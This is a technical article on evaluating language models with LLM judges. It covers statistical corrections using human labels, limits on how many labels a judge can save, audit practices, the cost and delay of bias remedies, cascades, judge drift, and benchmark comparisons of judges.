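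Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals for each graded model, along with the difference in J between models. A clear difference is a reason not to share labels, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still produced a false winner. The check also requires labels for each model, which reduces the amount of labelling that sharing saves.

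PPI++ is therefore the better default when a team can label a random sample of outputs from each model it grades. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from a set with a different pass rate and the team has evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

### Reporting uncertainty from few labels

The confidence interval for a corrected average must account for chance in the selection of both labelled and unlabelled outputs. Without the correction, intervals are narrow and wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 labels) as known and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six cases. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should.

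The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The paper doesn't compare these with intervals from the human labels alone, which would be about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. With so few labels, the judges seem to have added nothing, which is unsurprising given that their J was between 0.14 and 0.46 and PPI++ had to estimate its weight from fewer than 50 labels.

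The correction also matters when a team tests whether one model is better than another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that applies PPI to nine common significance tests. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate near its intended level, even with several judge biases at once. Ordinary tests on raw verdicts produced too many false positives. The package does not report statistics from a judge with fewer than 15 human labels, partly because earlier work found that PPI can do worse than ordinary methods when labels are very scarce. With only 15 labels, the interval will usually be too wide to separate similar models.

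### High agreement can hide a large bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge's agreement with people, which teams often cite to justify using it, is weak evidence that its averages are right. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of outputs, its average can still be up to 10 points too high or too low, depending on which way its mistakes go.

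Suppose 70% of model A's outputs are good and 80% of model B's are. The judge agrees with people on 90% of the outputs from each model, but all its mistakes on A are bad outputs that it passes, and all its mistakes on B are good outputs that it fails. It then scores A at 80% and B at 70%, which reverses the ranking. To rule out a reversal between two models that differ by 2 points, the judge would have to agree with people on more than 99% of the outputs from each.

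That is the worst case, but something similar happens when a judge grades models better than itself. Suppose several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right and more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, every extra right answer counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but when its answers replaced the true key, the ranking of the ten best models changed substantially.

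By contrast, a simulated judge that made random mistakes and was right only 60% of the time kept the ranking almost intact. Random mistakes lower every model's score in a similar way, while systematic ones can favour particular models.

### How many labels a judge can save

A correction with human labels removes the bias, so the remaining question is how many labels the judge saves. Dorner and colleagues prove that the answer depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited free verdicts, the judge can make each label worth at most

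1 / (1 − r²)

labels. No unbiased method can beat this if it uses only the verdicts and labels, and PPI++ reaches it.

| Correlation r | Each label is worth at most | Labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high r. If 95% of a model's answers are right and the judge passes 95% of them at random, the judge agrees with the human labels about 90% of the time and has no bias. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so r is 0 and using the judge saves no labels.

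The paper's best-known result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most double the value of the labels. For example, suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and a judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong answers and makes all its mistakes on right ones. It then rejects 20 answers, half of them right. This gives r² = 0.44, so each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge.

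If the model and the judge both make only 1 mistake in 100, the judge can still reject one right answer for every wrong one it rejects, and each human label is then worth 1.98 labels used without the judge. The proof shows that r² never exceeds 0.5, so the factor never exceeds 2, however the judge's mistakes are divided between right and wrong answers and however much more accurate the model is than the judge.

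A more general version covers judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a quarter as many, to 8. The actual value can be lower. In the example with 10 wrong answers, a judge that rejected all 10 and only 5 right answers would make half as many mistakes as the model, but each label would be worth 2.7 rather than 4.

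### Tests of the limit and ways around it

To test the limit on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as the answer key for six models. The best possible factor was below 2, often well below, except when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It did not reach 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded six models including itself, the factor came close to 2 for some but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest of three judges graded the weakest model.

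These models are all old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades. It should apply equally to a current judge grading a newer and better model. There are several possible ways around it:

- **Probabilities instead of verdicts.** When Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that an answer was right, the factor rose for every model. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.
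- **Separate corrections by subject.** A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. But when GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects. With the roles reversed, it exceeded 2 in only six subjects for one judge and one for the other.
- **Scores on a scale.** Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is no longer the most precise method when judges give scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. Estimating the average human score separately for each judge score, such as 1, 2 or 3, gave narrower intervals in their simulations.
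- **Tasks that are easier to judge than to do.** The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. A judge with a reliable reference answer, or one trained specially for the task, may make far fewer mistakes than the model it grades.

The limit of 2 also doesn't strictly apply to most pairwise comparisons, because the model's "accuracy" there is its win rate. That is about 50% for evenly matched models, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The formula with r still applies. If both answers win equally often and the judge has no preference for either model, r is twice the agreement minus 1, so the judge needs agreement above 85.4% to more than double the value of a label.

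### What a stronger judge adds

A stronger judge usually has a higher r, and the number of human labels needed falls quickly as r approaches 1. If a team would need 1,000 human labels alone to get the precision it wants, a judge with r = 0.7 reduces that number to 510, and one with r = 0.9 reduces it to 190.

Whether an upgrade raises r that much depends on the task. In tests by Norman and colleagues, 21 judges agreed with people on 78.8% to 85.1% of the MT-Bench pairs that had a clear winner. In evenly matched comparisons, that corresponds to an r of 0.58 to 0.70, so each human label combined with the judge's scores is worth between 1.5 and just under 2 human labels alone. Even the best judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by less than half.

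The gain is much larger on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. Cohen's kappa is close to r when the judge and the labels have a similar mix of verdicts. With kappa as an estimate of r, each label is worth about 1.7 labels with Claude Haiku 4.5 (kappa 0.653) and about 4.3 with Claude Opus 4.6 (kappa 0.875). A team would need roughly 570 labels with Haiku or 230 with Opus, instead of 1,000.

A newer or higher-rated model isn't always the better judge. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a higher J than GPT-4o-mini on one pair of models, a lower J on another and the same J on the third. These estimates are very rough, with fewer than 50 labels each. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes tests of 14 models that checked feedback. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but agreed too readily,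 and a model's Elo rating did not predict how well it caught bad feedback.

Even with an excellent judge, the team needs human labels to find out how good the judge is. A judge that was excellent last year may be no better than the models it grades this year, and then the limit of 2 applies again.

### What the labels can't fix

These methods correct an average, not individual verdicts. In the opening example, the judge passed about 1,000 more outputs than people would have, but the correction doesn't show which ones. It can correct a leaderboard or a monthly quality report, but it won't help a team that uses each verdict to choose an answer, block a message or reward a model in training. An overall correction may also be wrong for a subgroup, such as coding questions, unless that group has enough labels of its own.

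The correction also goes out of date when the graded model changes, because the old labels describe outputs that the model no longer produces, and the judge may make different mistakes on the new ones. If only the judge changes, the human labels remain valid, as Fiedler points out, so the team only has to run the new judge on the same labelled outputs and recalculate the correction.

Finally, the method treats the human labels as the truth. The corrected 68% is an estimate of what the labellers would have said about all the outputs. If they favour long answers too, the correction will preserve that bias. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers. When the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model, their labels are much less useful than expert labels and need correcting too.

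### Audit procedures

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that it has three parts:

1. Give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
3. Use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion, and run at least two different models on the same output.

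The human comparison is the most important part because a biased judge can still give stable scores and several judges can share a bias. In Lagonsin's account, the guidance covers detecting problems but not correcting the scores. A team that labels a random sample for the second step could use the same labels for PPI.

The correction shouldn't rely on labels that were used to improve the judge's prompt. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers, advises refining the prompt until the judge consistently matches a human-labelled set, then testing it on new inputs. The judge will probably look better on the examples used for tuning than on others, so a correction based on them would be too small.

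*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, using a modest set of labelled examples. In trials with six models on ten datasets, models could replace people only in some cases. A judge that passes such a test can still have a biased average score, so the test doesn't replace the statistical correction.

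Netflix audits its judge continuously, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese blog post about the company's account. The judge screens AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and it screened hundreds of thousands a week during the trial. People regrade about 300 a week, and the team retunes the judge if it has drifted. Another model checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason a human grader gave. People must approve any change to the grading criteria.

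Netflix hasn't published figures showing how well this works. If the 300 are a random sample and the judge agrees with people on about 90% of them, the weekly margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a sudden failure, but a slow decline would show up only over several weeks.

Random samples work poorly when failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain no unsafe outputs about 82% of the time, and the team will then learn almost nothing about whether the judge catches them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, dealt with this problem for 21 judges. The company built two synthetic sets, one to measure how often the judges flagged outputs and one of severe failures that the judges had to catch. It then changed some of the judge models, softened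 the grading criteria and required repeated runs to agree before flagging an output.

The share of flags that identified a real problem rose from 0.6% to 49%, and all 21 judges still caught every case in the severe set. But that set contains only the worst failures, so the result doesn't show how many milder failures the judges now miss under the softer criteria.

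## What each remedy costs in money, time and upkeep

Most remedies for bias make the judge read more, write more or answer more than once, and providers charge for every token it reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on each of the Claude models used below.

### Formulas for cost and delay

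The cost of a verdict is the sum of the costs of its calls:

cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

If all the calls are alike, the total cost is this amount times the number of calls. OpenAI uses the same formula in one of its rate cards, with an extra term for cached input.

Delay depends on which calls have to wait for others. Calls that don't need each other's results can run at the same time and form one stage:

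delay of a verdict = sum over the stages of the slowest call in each stage

time of a call = wait before the first token + output tokens / writing speed

The second formula fits published timings well. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) timed a Gemma judge that wrote a median of 172 tokens per verdict at 28 tokens a second. Writing should therefore take about 6.1 seconds, and the median call took 6.3 seconds.

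### One example, seven ways to judge

Suppose the instructions, the question and the two answers total 1,500 tokens. A bare verdict takes 10 output tokens, a verdict with reasoning takes 200, and built-in thinking adds 1,000. At Anthropic's list prices for late 2026, the cheap judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20.

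The delays assume a half-second wait and a speed of 100 tokens a second for both models. They show the effect of extra steps and extra writing, but not the real speeds of Haiku and Opus. A larger model is usually slower.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of 1,000 verdicts | Multiple of a plain call | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, plain call | 1 | 1,500 | 10 | $1.55 | 1.0 | 0.6 s |
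| Haiku, position swap | 2 in parallel | 3,000 | 20 | $3.10 | 2.0 | 0.6 s |
| Haiku, reasoning first | 1 | 1,500 | 200 | $2.50 | 1.6 | 2.5 s |
| Haiku, self-review | 2 in sequence | 3,100 | 210 | $4.15 | 2.7 | 3.1 s |
| Panel of three at Haiku's price | 3 in parallel | 4,500 | 30 | $4.65 | 3.0 | 0.6 s |
| Opus, no thinking | 1 | 1,500 | 10 | $6.20 | 4.0 | 0.6 s |
| Opus, with thinking | 1 | 1,500 | 1,010 | $26.20 | 16.9 | 10.6 s |

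Judging each pair a second time with the answers swapped doubles the price but adds almost no delay, because the two calls can run at the same time. The verdict still has to wait for the slower call. If one call in ten is unusually slow, and slow calls occur independently, 19% of swapped pairs and 27% of three-judge panels will include at least one slow call.

The calls in self-review can't run in parallel, because the judge must reach a verdict before reviewing it. The price in the table is for two calls, with the review and the new verdict both in the second. If the judge writes its new verdict in a third call, the price rises to about $6, almost as much as Opus with thinking turned off.

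Reasoning adds cost and delay because the judge has to write more. It is cheaper than a swap as long as the judge writes fewer than about 320 tokens. Norman and colleagues list the prices of their 21 judges but leave out output prices, on the grounds that judges write short verdicts. That is reasonable for a plain call, where output makes up 3% of the cost in this example, but output makes up 77% of the cost for Opus with thinking.

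Thinking can therefore affect the bill more than the choice of model. Haiku with 1,000 tokens of thinking would cost $6.55 per 1,000 verdicts, slightly more than Opus without thinking. A team that compares judges only by list price will miss this, especially if one of the models thinks at length by default.

### When a remedy on the cheap judge saves money

Adding a remedy to the cheaper judge saves money only if the total is less than the cost of a plain call to the stronger judge. Opus costs four times as much as Haiku, so Haiku is still cheaper with a swap (2.0 times the cost of a plain Haiku call), self-review (2.7), a panel of three (3.0) or reasoning in both orders (3.2). Self-review in both orders (5.4) and a panel that judges both orders (6) cost more than a plain call to Opus.

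Whether a remedy costs less than a stronger model depends heavily on which two judges a team compares. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs only twice as much as Haiku, so a swap on Haiku costs the same as a plain call to Sonnet. OpenAI, by contrast, has listed GPT-6 Astra at 100 times the price of GPT-6 Luna, so almost any remedy on Luna would still cost less than a plain call to Astra. But Luna was the judge that barely agreed with human voters in Han and Kim's tests, and its low price is no use if the remedies can't make its verdicts good enough.

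The price gap between full and mini models also changes from one generation to the next. In the April 2026 input prices that Norman and colleagues list, GPT-4o cost almost 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-5.4 cost only 3.3 times as much as GPT-5.4-mini. At those prices, a panel of five mini models would have cost about 30% as much as a single call to the full model in the older generation, but about 50% more than one in the newer generation.

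The comparison is fair only if the stronger judge doesn't also need the order swapped. If a team would swap the order with either judge, the relevant costs are $3.10 and $12.40, again a ratio of 4.

### Cached prompts and batch discounts

If many calls begin with the same text, the provider can cache its processed form and charge less for reusing it. On Haiku, reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing it to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal price. Providers set a minimum length for caching, so the short prompt in the example might not qualify.

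Caching helps most with long criteria and worked examples. Suppose a team adds 6,000 tokens of these before the 1,500 tokens in the example. Caching then cuts the cost of 1,000 verdicts from Haiku from $7.55 to $2.15, plus a small amount for writing the cache. The shared text has to come first because the cache only covers the part of a prompt that matches from the start. A swap can therefore reuse the criteria but not the answers, which appear in a different order. Self-review can reuse the whole first prompt if the review instructions come after it.

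Caching also narrows the price gap between cheap and strong judges. Cached text costs $0.10 per million tokens on Haiku, $0.20 on Opus 5.5 and $0.25 on Claude Fable 5.1. For this text, Opus costs twice as much as Haiku instead of four times, and Fable costs 2.5 times as much instead of the usual ten. With the 6,000 cached tokens, a whole plain verdict from Fable costs about 8 times as much as one from Haiku.

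Teams that can wait for their verdicts can also get a batch discount. Anthropic halves input and output prices for batches, and teams can combine this discount with caching. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, background requests to several recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, cost 30% less than standard if the team can wait up to two hours and 40% less for up to eight. An older page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a batch discount of 50%.

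For an overnight evaluation at half price, a swap on Haiku costs $1.55 per 1,000 pairs, the same as a plain call at the full rate. The discount does not change the relative cost of two judges from the same provider if both get the same percentage off.

Batches make sequential steps much slower, though. With an eight-hour window, a swap or a panel still takes at most eight hours. Self-review may take sixteen, because the second batch can't start until the first finishes.

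### Measured delays

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, describe a judge that writes nothing at all. PayPal uses it to decide which of about 148,000 records of coding sessions are suitable for training a model. It answers three fixed questions about each session, such as whether it is coding work, by calculating a probability for every permitted answer. Since it generates no text, output tokens add nothing to its delay. In October 2026, Weng and colleagues reported these timings for two versions and for the hosted frontier model that had done the job before:

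| Judge | Median time on the server | Average time seen by the user | Cost of 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, 4 billion parameters | 176 ms | 1.1 s | $0.06 |
| In-house, 27 billion parameters | 596 ms | 1.6 s | $0.62 |
| Hosted frontier model | – | 1.8 s | $6.30 |

Measured from request to result, the small judge took 1.1 seconds, the larger one 1.6 and the frontier model 1.8. The small judge looks ten times as fast as the frontier model only when its server time alone is compared with the frontier model's full time. Weng and colleagues expect that batching requests and placing the client closer to the server would remove most of the overhead beyond server time. The frontier model's 1.8 seconds is an average per session over calls that covered about 7.5 sessions each, so a single call took around 13 seconds if the calls ran one after another.

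The in-house costs are based on a price of $1.25 per hour for each graphics processor (GPU) and cover only the time spent judging. If the team also pays for the GPU while it waits for requests, the small judge costs about $0.38 per 1,000 sessions and the larger one about $1.68. Both are still well below $6.30.

These judges are unusual because they read a short summary of each session instead of two long answers. They were also trained on the frontier model's labels, so they may have learned its biases. On 200 test sessions, the small version matched those labels 85% of the time on whether a session was coding work, but only 68% of the time when choosing among eight kinds of work.

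Another way to save time is to use a judge that generates text faster. Most language models write one token after another, while a diffusion language model fills in a whole block of tokens and refines it over several steps. In November 2026, Casu and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model its developers built it from. On one GPU, with one request at a time, the median pairwise verdict took 1.2 seconds with the diffusion judge and 6.3 seconds with the ordinary one. Scoring a single answer took 1.4 seconds with the diffusion judge and 9.4 seconds with the ordinary one.

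Part of that gap arose because the diffusion judge wrote about half as many tokens per pairwise verdict. It also generated tokens 2.7 times as fast. The two judges agreed with human annotators about equally well, and misleading cues changed their verdicts about equally often, so the extra speed didn't seem to increase or reduce bias. The researchers timed only this pair of models, and other diffusion judges may not be as fast.

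Limiting the length of the output saves time but can lose verdicts. In the same test, the ordinary judge needed only 2.4 seconds with a limit of 64 tokens, but it ran out of space before giving a verdict on 14 of 150 pairs. When it scored single answers, it failed to give 57 of 150 scores. If the judge writes more about difficult answers, the missing verdicts will not be a random sample, and the limit could itself introduce bias.

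### Judges that supply rewards in training

A leaderboard may need a few thousand verdicts, but training a model can need a million. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Every remedy applied to the judge makes all those scores more expensive, and training may have to wait for the slowest score.

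In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check claims by breaking them into smaller questions. Training went through 5,464 claims twice, with eight attempts at each claim every time, or about 87,000 attempts in total. Five of the seven parts of the reward came from a 32-billion-parameter judge. The judge checked whether each question was answerable and focused, whether its answer was correct, and whether the verdict would change without it. At three questions per attempt, that comes to roughly 13 judge calls per attempt, or about 1.1 million in total before any reuse of stored results.

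The choice of remedy changes the cost of a leaderboard by only a few dollars, but it becomes a major expense in training. At the prices in the example, 1.1 million verdicts would cost about $1,700 with plain calls to Haiku, $3,400 with a swap and $29,000 with Opus and thinking.

Roy Dipta and colleagues reduced the cost by replacing the large judge with eight small classifiers of about 400 million parameters each. They trained each classifier for one of the judge's tasks, using labels from the large judge's earlier calls.

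| | Large judge | Eight small judges |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 120 hours on 2 GPUs | 48 hours on 1 GPU |
| Total computing | 240 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours |
| Accuracy on nine familiar test sets | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on CoverBench (unfamiliar) | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact (unfamiliar) | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Total computing fell by 80%, while accuracy fell by half a point on the familiar test sets and by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the others. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU-hours, so the first run required 72 in total. Five runs would take 264 GPU-hours, including training, instead of 1,200.

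That calculation leaves out the large judge's earlier calls, which supplied the labels. A team starting from nothing would have to pay for those too. The small judges probably also inherited some of the large judge's biases. The accuracy figures can't show this, because a model may pick up a habit that its judge scores highly without getting more claims wrong.

### Cascades

A cascade lets a cheap judge decide the easy cases and passes the others to a stronger one. Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi developed a version with a statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. It works in four steps:

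1. The cheap judge compares the same two answers several times. Each prompt contains a different set of example preferences, so each call imitates a different human annotator.
2. The average probability that these calls give to the preferred answer serves as the judge's confidence.
3. If the confidence is above a threshold, the verdict stands. If not, a stronger judge repeats the process with its own threshold.
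4. If the strongest judge is also below its threshold, the cascade gives no verdict.

The method sets its thresholds using pairs with human labels. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it while the accepted verdicts are still reliably good enough. Suppose a team wants at least 80% agreement with people, so at most 20% disagreement, and 200 labelled pairs are above a certain threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 30 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 15% and its 90% upper confidence limit is about 19%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 36, the upper limit is about 22% and the threshold is too low.

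With a probability chosen in advance, the accepted verdicts will agree with people at least as often as the team requires. This guarantee holds only if new pairs resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested the method on a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. Their cascade, which began with the small model Mistral 7B, guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of pairs. Part of that improvement comes from leaving out the hardest pairs, which GPT-4 had to judge when it worked alone.

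The savings are easy to calculate. If a cheap verdict costs 1, a strong one costs 15 and the cheap judge passes on 20% of pairs, the average cost is

1 + 0.20 × 15 = 4

which is 73% less than using the strong judge for everything. The cascade remains cheaper until the cheap judge passes on more than 93% of pairs. A ratio of 15 is close to the difference between plain Haiku and Opus with thinking in the earlier table. With those two judges, the average delay would be 2.7 seconds, but the pairs passed on would take 11.2 seconds because they go through both.

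Measuring confidence also adds to the bill. If it takes five cheap calls instead of one, the total cost rises from 4 to 8, or more if the example preferences make the prompts much longer. The method also needs probabilities, which many commercial judges don't provide. Counting how many of the calls agree could replace them, but it is a coarser measure.

A cascade is weakest when the cheap judge is confident in its biased verdicts. Suppose it is confident about 80 of 100 pairs and decides those itself, so only the other 20 go to the strong judge. If it gets 10 of its 80 wrong because it favours longer answers, the cascade can't exceed 90% accuracy, even if the strong judge gets all 20 right. Paying for a better strong judge won't raise that limit.

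Repeating the same question is a particularly poor test of a judge's confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed its result between Han and Kim's three runs, so a cascade that escalated pairs only when the runs disagreed would have escalated none. Swapping the order of the answers and escalating the pairs whose verdict flips (14.2% for that judge) would catch its position bias, at a cost of 2 + 0.142 × 15, or about 4.1, but would still miss a preference for long answers.

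Human labels offer some protection. In the example, the cheap judge is wrong on 10 of the 80 pairs it keeps, or 12.5%, so a team that requires 90% agreement would learn from the labels that its threshold is too low. But an average can hide a bias that affects only one kind of question, and the guarantee no longer applies if such questions become more common after the team sets the threshold.

### When the judge changes

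Norman and colleagues point out that hosted models can change over time, sometimes without notice. They collected their results within five weeks and describe them as a snapshot. A correction fitted to a hosted judge in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn.

Verdicts can drift a long way over time, as PayPal's stored labels show. Weng and colleagues had two new frontier judges label 500 old sessions. The judges agreed with each other on 376, but their shared label matched the stored one on only 101 of those, or 26.9%. Changes to the hosted models may have contributed, but the prompts and categories had also changed, and smaller models had supplied some of the old labels. With so few matches, comparing old and new verdicts would have been almost meaningless.

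Keeping the same model version prevents some of this. A team that runs its own judge can keep the model's weights and serving software unchanged, which was one of PayPal's reasons for bringing the work in-house. But the team also has to maintain the hardware and retrain the judge when the task changes. Training PayPal's small judge took 42 minutes on one GPU, so most of the work is preparing new labels. A team using a hosted judge can request a specific version if the provider offers one, but only until the provider retires it.

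A planned change of judge requires different checks for different remedies:

| Remedy | What to do when the judge changes |
|---|---|
| Position swap | Measure the flip rate again |
| Debiasing prompt | Test it again against neutral rewordings |
| Trained bias detector | Test it on the new judge's verdicts and retrain it if necessary |
| Correction for length or probabilities | Fit it again to the new verdicts |
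| Correction with human labels | Run the new judge on the same labelled outputs and recalculate |
| Cascade | Recalculate the thresholds |

A swap needs the least upkeep because it contains nothing fitted to a particular judge. A debiasing prompt is riskier when the judge changes, since the new judge may have the opposite bias. A public test set can't replace these checks, because only two of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested ranked in the top three on all three of their test sets.

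Once the labels exist, the checks cost very little. Running a judge on 200 stored pairs costs $0.31 with plain Haiku and $5.24 with Opus and thinking, so a team can afford to do it every week. The team can also test for drift, without human labels, by counting how many verdicts change between runs. If about 5% normally change, or 10 of the 200, then 20 changes in one week are unlikely to be due to chance, and the team should check whether the model has changed.

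If the team tracks scores over time, it should also run the old and new judges on the same outputs for a while. Running both costs more, but otherwise the team couldn't tell whether a jump in the scores came from the judge or the model it grades.

Prices need checking too. Google's price list shows batch rates for one Gemini model doubling on 1 January 2027, from $0.375 to $0.75 per million input tokens. If a team uses that model as its cheap judge and the stronger judge's price stays the same, the ratio of the stronger judge's price to the cheap judge's will halve, and a panel or a self-review may no longer save money.

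## A cheap corrected judge against an expensive one

Correcting a cheap judge is good value only if its corrected verdicts are about as good as those of the expensive judge it replaces. Few studies test this directly. Most compare the same judge with and without the remedy, and leave out the stronger model that a team could have bought instead.

The idea itself dates from 2023, when Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, tried to make GPT-3.5 a substitute for GPT-4. Their method, PORTIA, makes the judge read two long answers side by side, piece by piece:

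1. It cuts both answers at sentence ends into the same number of pieces, all of similar length.
2. It arranges the pieces in turn, so that the first piece of each answer comes before the second piece of either.
3. The judge compares the answers in both orders. If the verdicts match, the result stands.
4. If they differ, PORTIA moves the cuts so that the paired pieces have as many words in common as possible, and the judge tries again.

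When GPT-3.5 had to pick a winner, PORTIA raised the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders from 78.1% to 88.6%. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of pairs at 9.57% of GPT-4's cost, and that five human raters agreed with it more than with GPT-4 alone.

Both models are now outdated, and the evidence was weaker than it sounds. Measuring agreement with GPT-4 counts GPT-4's mistakes as correct. Plain GPT-4 was still more consistent when naming a winner, at 93.4%. PORTIA also gave the judge a second attempt at a consistent verdict, which the plain prompt did not.

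### Gemini 2.5 Flash against four other judges

Soumik made a much broader comparison, using five judges in nine ways. One was a plain prompt, and the others were remedies such as swapping the order, scoring by criteria, reasoning first, repeated votes, panels and reference answers. The judges compared 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar.

The most successful remedy on MT-Bench combined three of these. The judge scored the answers on five criteria and reasoned step by step in one response, then did the same with the order swapped. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. The table shows agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench, along with how often the judge's result was a tie:

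| Judge | Plain | Swap | Criteria | Reasoning | Combined | Ties, plain | Ties, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 4% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 3% | 16% |
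| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 4% | 21% |

With the combined remedy, Flash cost about $0.001 per verdict and Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.015. Soumik concludes that a mid-tier judge with the right remedy can outperform frontier judges at a much lower cost. The study did not measure delay.

Flash's lead over Claude is only six pairs out of 400. The 95% intervals are 67% to 76% for Flash and 65% to 74% for Claude, so they mostly overlap. Soumik tests each remedy against the same judge's plain prompt, but does not test one judge against another. Flash's 71.0% is also the highest of the 25 results in the table, and the highest of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

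A safer conclusion is that Flash and Claude performed about equally well with the same remedy, and Flash was fifteen times cheaper. The evidence is stronger that each improved on its own plain prompt. Flash gained 7.5 points and Claude 11.5, and both gains remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained almost nothing from any remedy in the table, so a team can't assume that what worked for Flash will work for its own judge.

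The price gap is also specific to these models. Newer pairs, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.5, are much closer in price.

### How much of the gain comes from ties

People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs (24%) ties. With the plain prompt, Flash called only 17 ties, so it disagreed with people on at least 80 pairs. On data with this many ties, recording a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers can raise its agreement with people, even if it gets no better at picking winners.

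The swap-only results show this most clearly. The swap uses the plain prompt, so apart from random variation its only effect is to turn some wins into ties. Flash's gain of 4.7 points from the swap must therefore come almost entirely from pairs that people also called ties.

The combined remedy uses the same rule. Compared with the plain prompt, it gave Flash 48 more ties and 30 more correct results, so better handling of ties could account for the whole gain. Tie handling is probably not the only cause, because reasoning and criteria each added about 2 points without a swap. Soumik did not test the merged prompt in a single order, which would have separated the two effects.

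More ties did not help every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12 ties to 62 and its agreement fell by half a point, so its extra ties can't have matched the human ones very well. With the plain prompt, Claude called 98 ties, about as many as people did, but often on the wrong pairs. Reasoning cut its ties to 14 and raised its agreement by 7.3 points.

LLMBar has no ties, and the judges' accuracy there looks quite different:

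| Judge | Plain | Swap | Criteria | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
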